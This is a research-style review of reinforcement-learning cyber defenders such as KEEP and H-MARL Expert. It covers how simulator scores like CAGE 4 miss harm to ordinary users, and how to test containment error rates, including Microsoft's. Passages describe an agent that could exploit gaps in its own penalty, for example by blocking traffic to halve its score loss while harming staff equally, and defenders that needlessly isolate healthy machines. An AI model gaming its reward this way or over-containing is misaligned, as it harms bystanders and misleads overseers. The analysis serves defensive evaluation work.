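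In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) explicitly raise the concern that attackers could provoke a defender into overreacting. Their system requires the defender to gather certain evidence before it can contain anything. It also pairs a policy that looks for threats with a more cautious one that challenges it, and can refer the decision to a person when the two strongly disagree. On recorded network traffic, the system produced false positives in 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods, and still caught 96% of attacks.

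That is a large improvement, but 1.8% would still mean 180 false positives in 10,000 harmless cases. Recorded attackers also can't adapt to the defence. The design relies on at least one source of evidence staying trustworthy, so an attacker who could falsify every source would defeat the cross-checking.

### When harder attackers make a harsher defender

Training against severe attackers could make a defender more aggressive towards ordinary users. If the attackers are stealthy, for example, the defender may learn to suspect machines that show no sign of compromise. Suppose half the machines it judges in training are compromised, and healthy machines never raise alerts. A machine with no alerts then has about a 5% chance of being compromised if monitoring detects 95% of break-ins, but a 47% chance if monitoring detects only 10%.

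With the CAGE 2 reward and 50 steps left, restoring an ordinary user's machine is worthwhile once the chance of an intrusion exceeds 20%. The defender trained against stealthy attackers should therefore restore a machine that has shown no sign of trouble, while the other defender should leave it alone. On a real network where one machine in a thousand is compromised, a quiet machine has a less than 0.1% chance of being compromised in either case. A trained policy doesn't adjust to this lower rate, so the first defender would still restore quiet machines, and almost every such restore would be needless.

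The figures from Potteiger and colleagues are consistent with this. Retraining against stealth alone produced the largest extra loss against B-line, at 10 points. But without a count of restores, it is impossible to tell whether KEEP had become more aggressive or defended less well. Every attacker in the training mixture was also a real threat, so KEEP never trained on a quiet network.

Adding an attacker that frames healthy machines would make the defender more cautious, but it could make it too cautious. In the two-by-two example, a defender trained only against framing always checks first. It then loses 5 points to a real break-in, compared with 4 for a defender trained against both attacks. Double oracle reduces this risk because it keeps earlier opponents in the table while the defender learns to handle new ones.

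Quiet days need separate treatment. The worst-case objective considers only the opponent that hurts the defender most, and an attacker that does nothing will almost never be that opponent. Adding such an attacker to the table would therefore change little. A designer could instead reserve a fixed share *q* of the score for days without an attack:

maximise (1 − *q*) · min over *ρ* of *J*(*π*, *ρ*) + *q* · *J*(*π*, no attacker)

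If *q* were 0.5, needless restores on quiet days would count for half the score, no matter how severe the attackers became. The simulated quiet days would need to include ordinary users and misleading alerts.

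## What do simulator scores say about harm to users?

The CAGE 4 score reflects users' losses better than the CAGE 2 score does, because defenders in CAGE 4 lose points when simulated users cannot work. But the score is a single number that also includes the attacker's damage and a penalty missing from the published reward tables.

### How the simulated users work

*CAGE Challenge 4* is the competition's own documentation from TTCP (the Technical Cooperation Program), a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The simulated network belongs to a fictional military that flies drones, and includes a headquarters, two deployed networks that each have a restricted and an operational zone, and a contractor's network that no agent defends.

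Every machine has a simulated user, called a green agent, which works locally, does nothing or tries to reach a service picked at random from those the current mission phase allows. Each piece of work has a 1% chance of raising a false alert, because ordinary work such as moving data between machines can look like an attack. Ten machines whose users worked at every step would raise about 50 false alerts in a 500-step episode. The defender can't ignore alerts about users, because they also occasionally let the attacker in.

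A user's task fails if the machine is down, as happens during the five steps of a restore. It also fails if the user can't make a valid connection, perhaps because a defender has blocked traffic between two zones. The attacker can also cause failures by degrading a machine it controls. The defenders lose the same number of points whoever caused the failure.

The table gives the points deducted for three events, in this order: a user's local work fails, a user can't reach a service, and either the attacker disrupts a machine or a user connects to a compromised service.

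| Zone | Before the missions | During mission A | During mission B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Contractor | 0, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Restricted A | 1, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |
| Operational A | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Restricted B | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Operational B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 10 |
| Internet | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

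Suppose the payroll office is at headquarters. Restoring a clerk's computer deducts up to five points for lost work if the clerk tries to work at every step, and none if the clerk is idle throughout. The same restore in Operational Zone A during mission A deducts up to 50. These penalties depend on how much work users lose, but they can't represent pay day. Headquarters has the same penalties in every phase, and users choose services at random, so the payroll server is never busier than usual.

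### The penalty missing from the tables

Rice, Park and Kwasinski began their November 2026 audit, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, by reproducing two defenders that other researchers often use as baselines. KEEP averaged −191.34, close to its published score of −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, close to its published −129.53. KEEP had finished only fifth of 14 in the competition, but none of the four teams above it released its code.

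A comment in the code describes the one-point restore penalty as a fixed deduction for the machine's downtime, but the penalty isn't listed in the challenge's reward tables. Rice and colleagues worked out its effect by running both defenders on the same 100 episodes.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Restores ordered per episode | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Share of the loss due to the restore penalty | 41.4% | 27.3% |
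| Points lost for all other reasons | 109.86 | 99.23 |

H-MARL Expert scored 51 points better than the other defender, and 40 of those points come from the flat penalty on restores, which it orders less often. A restore that interrupts somebody's work counts twice, once through that penalty and once through the failed tasks.

The penalty is unreliable even as a rough count of disruption, because the simulator also applies it to restores that never happen. When a busy agent is told to carry out a restore, the simulator discards the order but the team still loses the point. The observation described in the challenge's documentation doesn't show whether an agent is busy, though KEEP and H-MARL Expert both get this information another way.

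When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, H-MARL Expert sent about 146 restores per episode to busy agents. The simulator discarded them all but penalised them, so the score fell from −136 to −282. The actions that ran were the same as before at every step of all 100 episodes, so no user would have noticed a difference. KEEP lost about 100 points in the same test, almost entirely through the same penalty.

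Discarded orders can also inflate counts taken from a defender's own output, as they may have done for Silva's restores. Castro and colleagues grouped 499 actions from their language-model defender by the reasons it gave. In one group of 101, the model ordered an analysis while its previous action, placing a decoy, was still in progress, so the analysis was never carried out.

### How much depends on the defender's random choices

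KEEP gives each possible action a probability and then picks one at random. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that set up the network but not the ones the policy uses, so running it twice gives two different scores. Rice and colleagues replayed the same 100 episodes with four sets of random numbers for the policy. The scores of a single episode had a standard deviation of 59.39 points between replays, while the episodes themselves differed from one another by only 21.03. The policy's share of the variation is therefore

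59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

with a margin of error that runs from 71.6% to 99.8%. This share includes whatever the attacker and the users did differently because the defender had acted differently.

Averaging over 100 episodes removes much of this noise, but two runs of the same KEEP policy still differed by up to 14.9 points. The competition's top two entries were 4.65 points apart, so their order may well be due to chance.

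The people on a network live through a single episode, so an average over 100 episodes can hide how bad theirs might be. Across replays with the same network and starting conditions, the standard deviation of the score was 36.5 points in the median episode and 335.4 in the most variable one. The defender's random choices could therefore make the difference between an ordinary outcome and a very bad one. The score alone doesn't show whether the bad replays involved more successful attacks or more interruptions by the defender. KEEP scored −552 when its policy always took the most probable action, so removing the randomness this way isn't a remedy.

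### Which machines KEEP restores

Restore precision, the share of restores that were correct, measures needless disruption more directly. Rice and colleagues calculated it for KEEP in two ways.

| A restore counts as correct if | KEEP's precision |
|---|---|
| The attacker was on the machine just before the restore finished | 45.6% |
| An alert had named the machine since its last restore or removal of malware | 71.6% |

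KEEP completed 77.1 restores per episode. By the first measure, about 35 of them removed an attacker and 42 took down a clean machine. The attacker was on 18.9% of the defended machines at an average step, so KEEP picked compromised machines more than twice as often as random selection would have. Even so, most of the people it interrupted were using clean machines. The measure also slightly overstates KEEP's accuracy, because it counts a restore as correct if the attacker arrives while the restore is under way.

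At five steps each, the 42 needless restores add up to about 210 machine-steps of lost service. If zones average ten machines, the seven defended zones have about 35,000 machine-steps in an episode, so the loss is roughly 0.6%. This is small overall, but it all falls on whoever was using those machines, and precision doesn't measure how many people were affected.

The second measure assesses the grounds for each decision, but it doesn't show whether the interruption achieved anything, because some alerts come from users' own work and the list of named machines grows until a defender deals with them. At any given step, the list covered 38% of the defended machines, and the attacker was on 28.5% of those.

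Together, the two figures mean that at least 26% of KEEP's restores, or 20 per episode, were of clean machines that an alert had named. Examining the machine first might have prevented many of these. At least another 28% were of machines that no alert had named. A fixed rule requiring an alert before a restore could have blocked these, though it would also have blocked any on machines with a real intruder.

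Precision figures from different papers are hard to compare. KEEP scores 33.3% when malware removals are counted with restores, but a paper on a newer defender, ACDZero, gives KEEP 61% without defining a correct action. H-MARL Expert scored 75.4% for restores and removals together, on its own developers' slightly stricter measure. The comparison with KEEP's 33.3% is rough because the two scoring programs differ, but it suggests that H-MARL Expert disrupted far fewer uninvolved users. The 11-point difference outside the restore penalty hardly reflects this.

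### Equal scores and unequal losses

Suppose two defenders protect the headquarters network, each restore makes two tasks fail, and the attacker causes no other failures. The numbers are invented, but the penalties come from CAGE 4.

| | Restores rarely | Restores readily |
|---|---|---|
| Restores, at 1 point each | 10 | 60 |
| Tasks users lose to restores, at 1 point each | 20 | 120 |
| Disruptions by the attacker, at 3 points each | 50 | 0 |
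| Score | −180 | −180 |

The second defender stops the attack completely but causes users to lose six times as many tasks. Some organisations would prefer the second defender, since 50 disruptions by an attacker could be much worse than 100 extra lost tasks. An operator who sees only the two scores can't make that choice.

The score also doesn't show how the losses are distributed among individuals. The 120 lost tasks could be two each for 60 people, or 40 each for three payroll clerks who then miss the bank's deadline. Just 12 failed tasks in an operational zone during its mission would deduct as many points as all 120.

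CAGE 4 makes it hard to recover these details. The evaluation script doesn't record the reward at each step or which machines the attacker controls, and the simulator's function for breaking the reward down by machine stops with an error. Rice and colleagues recommend fixing both the script and the function, and ask researchers to publish how many restores were ordered and how many ran. With those fixes, researchers could tell whether a task failed because a defender had taken a machine down or because of the attacker.

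### What the 2026 guidance asks for

The guidance by Hicks and colleagues covers the whole design of a training environment, from the choice of network to the final evaluation. Several of its recommendations bear directly on users:

- Before building anything, designers should write down the organisation's own requirements, such as which data must stay available.
- Simulated users should produce realistic traffic and harmless oddities that get in the way of detection. Designers should check their behaviour against real logs where possible, and could use language models to play them.
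- Actions should take realistic amounts of time, because a restore that finishes instantly interrupts nobody.
- The reward should not treat restoring one person's computer as equal to restoring an operational server.
- Evaluators should look beyond the average reward to where on the network the defender acts and which actions it favours.

CAGE 4 already gives its actions different durations, and its penalties for failed work differ between some machines. But it applies the same penalty to every restore, which breaks the fourth recommendation, and its simulated users choose their tasks at random, which falls short of the second.

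The guidance recommends sparse rewards, but in the form that Bates and colleagues tested, these give an agent no reason to avoid a needless restore. Hicks and colleagues describe the goal of defence as a system that keeps meeting its users' demands while its machines stay uncompromised. A sparse reward could fit that goal if the agent earned a point only when both conditions held. Hicks and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, how often attackers hit machines, which machines they hit and what kind of attack they use, but the number of users the defender interrupted should be measured too.

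### Whose losses the simulators leave out

Some simulators let a designer treat one machine as more important than another. For example, Mujtaba and colleagues' extension of CAGE 2 has an adjustable weight for each host. In their tests, though, they gave all the critical servers equal weight, and their overall measure of resilience gave confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and availability only 0.2. These weights rank machines and security goals, but they don't reflect how urgently a particular user, such as a clerk with a deadline today, needs access.

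PrimAITE, a UK simulator, comes closer. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* describes it as more realistic than Yawning Titan, with background users who follow a "pattern of life". Hicks and colleagues add that designers can set this pattern for each machine, along with the information machines need to exchange. A designer could therefore make the payroll server busy at the end of each month. Somebody would still have to write enough realistic schedules, and the reward would have to deduct more for an interruption on those days.

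These simulators model lasting harm less often. In CAGE 4, the penalties for lost work stop when the machine is restored, so the score leaves out late wages and work lost since the last backup. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) adds an action to CybORG that isolates a machine until the defender reconnects it, and deducts points for the disruption. A simulated user can therefore be locked out for a long time, but the harm still ends when the machine is reconnected.

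*NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) includes permanent damage in its scores. In two scenarios with industrial controllers, the defender loses 10,000 points if the attacker physically destroys one. In a ransomware scenario, the defender gains 5 points for isolating a compromised machine and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. Ignoring the small penalty for the action itself, isolating a machine raises the expected score whenever the chance that it is compromised is above 29%.

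The large penalty for losing a controller could make a defender more disruptive. If wrongly isolating a machine also deducted 2 points in the industrial scenarios, the defender would gain by isolating one whenever that had more than a 0.02% chance of saving a controller. To balance this, a designer would have to penalise lasting damage by the defender just as heavily, such as when it cuts a controller off from the system that supervises it.

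NetForge RL also reports the share of service that stays up, so a researcher can spot a defender that keeps intruders out by shutting the network down. But it simulates ordinary users only as background log entries, which can mislead the defender but don't represent any work that its actions could disrupt.

A hospital testbed offers a more realistic way to study serious harm. *An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed that runs emulated health records alongside building controls such as heating and ventilation. The researchers warn that blocking traffic or isolating a service could interrupt essential care. They want staff to be able to approve or overrule high-impact actions, but leave this for future work. Their trained agent so far only tightens firewall rules against password guessing, and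 the main results cover the testbed's computing load, its response times and the path of one attack. Researchers could use the same set-up to record how long a defender made health records or ventilation controls unavailable.

None of these simulators appears to score harm to the owners of outside systems. CAGE 4 comes closest because it includes an Internet zone and a contractor's network, but the penalties for the Internet zone are always zero, and those for the contractor's network are zero once a mission begins. The contractor's staff could therefore lose their connection to the base for a whole mission without lowering the defenders' score. Microsoft's seizure of the No-IP domains cut off millions of uninvolved addresses, and CAGE 4 would give a similar action no penalty if all those addresses were in the Internet zone.

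## What evidence would show that the training works on real networks?

Simulator results can show that training made a defender more careful in that simulator. To show that the training would also reduce harm to people on a real network, researchers would have to compare two defenders that differ only in the training, count the people each one cuts off, and repeat the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions. No published study appears to do all of this, but several do part of it.

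### A decisive experiment

Suppose developers train two copies of an agent on the same attacks for the same length of time. One copy trains on a network with innocent users and loses points for interrupting them. The other trains without those users.

Any defender can spare bystanders by doing less, so a fair comparison must account for how readily each copy acts. Developers can adjust this in most agents, for example by changing how confident the agent must be before it isolates a machine. They should therefore run each copy at several settings and compare the two at settings where the attacker does equal damage. The invented numbers below show hours lost to the attack and hours of work lost because of the defender's actions.

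| Setting | Attack damage, without the training | Lost work, without | Attack damage, with the training | Lost work, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 40 | 40 | 22 |
| Normal | 20 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Eager | 12 | 120 | 20 | 52 |

When the trained and untrained copies both allow 20 hours of damage, the training cuts lost work by 26%, from 70 hours to 52. At the normal setting, the cut appears to be 57%, from 70 hours to 30, but the trained copy also lets the attacker do more damage.

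The closest published comparison is the cyber-range test by Nyberg and colleagues, who trained one agent on clean alerts and another on alerts with errors mixed in. The table gives average penalty points with simulated office workers on the network. The simple rule acts against any machine or connection that shows a sign of attack.

| Defender | Direct attacker: attack damage | Direct attacker: disruption by the defender | Exploring attacker: attack damage | Exploring attacker: disruption by the defender |
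|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Simple rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Trained on clean alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Trained with errors | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

Against the direct attacker, training with errors cut disruption by 65%, while attack damage rose by 15%. Security was nearly equal, so this is good evidence that the training helped. Against the exploring attacker, disruption fell by 55% but attack damage rose by 67%, so part of the gain may have come from acting less. The two people who faced the exploring attacker allowed almost exactly as much damage as the agent trained on clean alerts, with less than a tenth of the disruption. Two people is a small sample, but their results suggest that a defender could cause far less disruption without losing security.

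Against the direct attack, no defender scored better on total points than doing nothing, including the people, who lost 2,956. Under this scoring, the attack did too little damage to justify much of a response. Attack damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much before the agent trained with errors did better than no defender.

Running the attack with no defender is also a way to check that the attack works. During some early runs, the attack software was malfunctioning, and Nyberg and colleagues at first thought their defenders were blocking it. They found the fault only when they ran the attack undefended. After that, they began each day with an undefended run.

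### Counting harm independently

The experiment should count harm with a measure that neither copy trained on, because an agent can learn to exploit gaps in its own penalty. In Nyberg and colleagues' scoring, blocking a machine's traffic to other parts of the network carries half the penalty of switching the machine off. Their payroll server is in a different part of the network from the office staff's computers, so blocking its traffic would cut those staff off from it as completely as switching it off. An agent that learned to block the server instead would halve its penalty while doing the staff the same harm.

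The same scoring counts disruption from the moment the agent sends an order, although some orders never ran. Recording each user's failed tasks and the time until the user could resume work would avoid both problems. The developers should choose this measure, and the level of attack damage at which they will compare the copies, before they see any results.

Both copies should then be tested with networks, users and attackers that they did not meet in training. Nyberg and colleagues removed up to three machines at random before each run, which did not significantly change any defender's score. The attacker's strategy mattered most, but adding office workers also raised the disruption penalty of the agent trained with errors from 1,541 points to 4,157 against the direct attacker. New attackers and new patterns of work are therefore probably a harder test than a slightly different network layout.

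Comparing one trained copy of each kind is not enough, because training the same agent twice can produce copies that behave differently. Hicks and colleagues recommend several independent training runs for this reason. If developers train three copies with users and three without, and the users make no difference, all three copies trained with users will still do better than the other three one time in 20 by luck. With five copies of each kind, the chance falls to one in 252. Running each copy through more episodes can't replace training more copies, but it does reduce the noise from an agent's random choices, which the CAGE 4 audit found to be large.

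### How many clean cases are enough?

A defender that never isolates a healthy machine during a test may still do so later. If the true chance of a wrongful isolation is *p* per case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record that long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

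| Cases with no wrongful isolation | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

OpenSec tests each model on 40 episodes. A new model with a perfect record there could still wrongly contain something in 7% of similar episodes. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 cases with no wrongful containment, or about 4,700 cases with one.

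Even a good defender can fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake. Developers who expect a rate near the limit should plan a much larger test and not stop testing as soon as the results look good.

The cases also have to be independent, and alerts from the same network rarely are. A defender that mistakes a health check for an attack once will probably do so again. Suppose 3,000 harmless alerts come from 30 networks, 100 from each, and outcomes on the same network have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 275 independent cases, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

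Comparing two defenders takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the mistake rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 cases for each defender, but only about 430 to detect a fall from 10% to 5%. It therefore makes sense to compare the defenders on deliberately confusing cases, such as a scan followed by a backup login, where mistakes are common. Researchers would then test the better defender separately on ordinary traffic to estimate how often it makes mistakes in normal use.

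### When almost every machine is healthy

A defender that wrongly isolates only 0.1% of healthy hosts can still make more wrong isolations than correct ones if healthy hosts greatly outnumber compromised ones. Suppose a network has 10,000 hosts, of which 5 are compromised, and the defender judges each host once. It will wrongly isolate about 10 of the 9,995 healthy hosts and correctly isolate at most 5, so about two-thirds or more of its isolations will be wrong.

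As with KEEP's restores, precision is the share of isolations that are right. If *c* is the share of hosts that are compromised, *s* the share of those that the defender isolates, and *f* the share of healthy hosts that it isolates, then

precision = *cs* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

To reach 99% precision on this network, even a defender that catches every compromised host could wrongly isolate only about one in 200,000 healthy hosts. Showing that it meets that rate would take about 600,000 decisions on healthy hosts without a wrongful isolation. A defender that judges all 10,000 hosts daily would make about that many decisions in 60 days, but that period might include only two pay days.

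A second check helps a great deal if it uses different evidence from the alert. Suppose the defender examines each of the 15 suspect hosts before isolating it, and the examination clears 99% of the healthy hosts and none of the compromised ones. The expected number of wrongful isolations falls from 10 to 0.1, and precision rises from 33% to 98%. If the examination relies on the same misleading log that raised the alert, it may clear hardly any of the healthy hosts.

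### From the simulator to a live network

Researchers can approach real use in stages, each of which provides evidence that the previous one can't.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Whether the training changes behaviour, over thousands of repeatable attacks | Whether real alerts, users and attackers resemble the simulated ones |
| Copied network | Whether real commands work and which services they interrupt | How often misleading events occur in daily use |
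| Running silently beside analysts | How often the defender would have isolated a healthy machine | What would have happened after it acted |
| Limited authority, reversible actions | How much work people actually lose | The effects of stronger actions, or of very rare disasters |

#### Between simulators

According to Hicks and colleagues, a simulator can differ from reality because its network, users or attackers behave unrealistically, or because the agent receives information and chooses actions in a form that no real system offers. For example, CAGE 2 by default shows the defender everything the attacker does.

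In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) measured how well attack agents, rather than defenders, perform when only the simulator changes. They trained the agents in CyberWheel and ran them in other simulators without retraining, using a hand-written translation between the simulators' observations and actions. The success rate fell from 99.1% in CyberWheel to 47.4% in NetSecGame, a fairly similar simulator.

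Saika and colleagues then added a neural network that makes observations from the two simulators look more alike. With it, the agent succeeded in 60.5% of attempts in CyberWheel and 45.2% in NetSecGame. They report that this cut the gap between the two success rates by 70%, but the gap shrank because the agent did worse in CyberWheel, the old simulator, while doing no better in NetSecGame.

The extra network mattered much more in CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel. The agent won all 20 attempts with the extra network. Without it, the agent won none and effectively did nothing. A defender that failed this way would protect nobody, but it would look perfect on a count of wrongful isolations because it would never interrupt anyone.

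Saika and colleagues also compared their agents' behaviour with that of an agent on a network of virtual machines and containers. The mix of actions was somewhat more similar after translation, but this is weak evidence of whether the attacks would succeed, and the researchers leave full results to later work. Defenders moved to a new network also need to recognise what innocent users look like there.

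#### On a copied network

A copied network runs real software, so it can expose faults that a simulator's designers never thought of. Nyberg and colleagues found several. Their first version of the blocking action also stopped the blocked machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there. Some orders failed because the monitoring system's queues were full. The simulated office workers could originally switch machines on, and they kept undoing the defender's shutdowns, as real staff might well do, until the researchers removed that ability.

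These tests also show that simulator training can carry over poorly to a real network. Against the exploring attacker, the agent trained on clean simulated alerts lost 14,270 points in total, more than were lost with the simple rule or with no defender. Part of the difficulty came from a mistake in the connection between the network and the agents, which hid one kind of attack step from the agents.

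For language models, the nearest equivalent is *SecRespond*, which tests their responses to ten compromised cloud machines. The researchers built and attacked the machines for the test, choosing the mix of attacks from an analysis of 372 real compromised hosts. Each model received a copy of a machine's disk and its security alerts, then wrote reports on the intrusion and a repair plan. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions had raised an alert. These are the results for 4 of the 23 models.

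| Model | Finding the problems | Planning the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.7 refused one of the ten cases, so its averages cover nine. No model found and planned to fix every problem on any machine. Three language models did the grading, and their scores agreed closely with a security expert's on a sample of 60 items. Stronger models have come out since and may well score higher.

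The models' plans usually began with a sensible fix but were incomplete. They rarely included a check that normal services still worked after the clean-up. An agent that skips this check can cause collateral harm, such as taking payroll offline, without detecting it. Written instructions based on experts' routines helped considerably in some cases, raising GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine from 26% to 83%, but they made GLM-5.1 worse at finding problems on two other machines.

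SecRespond can't measure collateral harm itself, because nobody carries out the plans and none of the machines is healthy. It would need healthy machines with suspicious alerts, and working copies to run the plans on.

#### Beside human analysts

The next stage is to connect the defender to a live network and record what it would do, without letting it act. Analysts handle the same alerts without seeing its proposals, so the proposals can't influence their decisions. This gives the first direct estimate of how often the defender would isolate healthy machines when attacks are as rare as usual. A network with 200 harmless alerts a day would produce 3,000 in 15 days, though that period might not include less frequent events such as a pay day.

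The analysts' verdicts can be wrong, so somebody should recheck a random sample several weeks later, including alerts that both the analysts and the defender dismissed. Silent running also tests only the defender's first move in each incident. If the defender proposes isolating the payroll server, the server stays connected, so nobody learns how many clerks would have lost work or what the attacker would have done next.

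#### With limited authority

The operator could then let the defender take a few actions that staff can quickly undo, such as isolating an office computer for 15 minutes. Each week, the operator could choose at random whether to run the copy trained with innocent users or the copy trained without them, and staff would record the working time lost under each. Real intrusions would probably be too rare to show whether the two copies protected the network equally well, so authorised testers would have to attack it regularly under both.

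Only this stage measures harm to real people, but the limits that make it safe also narrow what it can show. Good results with office computers don't show that the defender should have authority over the payroll server. An undo button also can't reverse some consequences, such as a missed bank deadline.

### Published error rates for automatic containment

Automatic containment is already in wide use. Attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security software, combines signals from devices, accounts and email to identify an attack in progress, then isolates devices or disables accounts without waiting for a person. Microsoft introduced it in stages much like those above. The company tests new detectors in audit mode, which normally means recording decisions without acting on them, and then releases them gradually. Customers' security staff can undo every action and exempt particular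 machines and accounts, although Microsoft advises against exemptions.

Microsoft staff have published most of the available error rates. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, describe a system that estimates which files, addresses and accounts are malicious and supplies those estimates to attack disruption. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) covers a different agent, which raises alerts. The only outside test here is the *MSFT XDR CyberRisk Validation Report* (2024) by SecureIQLab, a laboratory that tests security products.

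| Source | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's documentation | At least 99% precision for containment | Microsoft, using its models' outputs, related signals and expert classification |
| Freitas and Gharib | 99% precision for attack disruption | Customers' feedback and security experts' manual review |
| *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection* | 80.1% precision for alerts | Customers, who graded 1,088 alerts at 208 organisations |
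| SecureIQLab | 100% for resistance to false positives | The laboratory |

A precision of 99% means that about one containment in 100 is wrong, not that the software wrongly contains 1% of healthy machines, which on a network of 10,000 would be about 100 machines at a time. If the figure is accurate, it is far better than any simulated defender has achieved. KEEP, for example, restored a compromised machine less than half the time. The difference isn't surprising, because attack disruption acts only when it is highly confident and leaves the rest to people.

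The lower figure for alerts shows why that restraint matters. An analyst can work with alerts that are wrong one time in five, but a defender that isolated a machine for every alert would cause a lot of needless disruption. Many of the false alerts came from administrators' ordinary work that resembled an attack, the same confusion as in the payroll example.

The 99% is hard to interpret, partly because Microsoft's models help decide which containments count as correct. A model's mistake could therefore also hide the evidence of that mistake. Freitas and Gharib's system gives the highest possible suspicion score to any alert that has already led to automatic disruption, then spreads suspicion to connected items. A wrongful containment could therefore make other innocent machines or accounts look suspicious, although customers' reports of false positives pull the scores back down. Customer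 feedback on the alerting agent was also sparse and uneven, with ten organisations supplying 23% of the grades.

An average across customers also hides differences between them. A defender with 99% precision on the network of 10,000 hosts with 5 compromised would have a precision of about 91% on a network where compromised hosts are a tenth as common, because it would make just as many mistakes but far fewer correct isolations. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes the danger of attackers deliberately provoking containment, which can also lower precision.

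SecureIQLab's perfect score at least comes from outside Microsoft. Its strength as evidence depends on how many harmless activities the test included. With 40, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000.

Microsoft has also described a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after first detecting an attack. Selecting a response took 102 of those seconds. The isolation was time-limited, and Microsoft found no further malicious activity. The case shows that automatic containment can be fast and effective, but one success chosen by the vendor can't show how often containment goes wrong.

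Precision also doesn't measure how much people lose from containments, whether correct or mistaken. Microsoft already assesses each detector's overall impact when it chooses detectors for critical machines, so it may have some of the data needed for a better measure.

An independent audit could settle much of this. Outside analysts could draw 3,000 containments at random, decide which were wrong, and ask the affected organisations how many hours of work each containment interrupted. If 30 were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 0.7% and 1.4%. The audit would test Microsoft's figure without relying on customer complaints, and it would measure the work lost to both correct and wrong containments.
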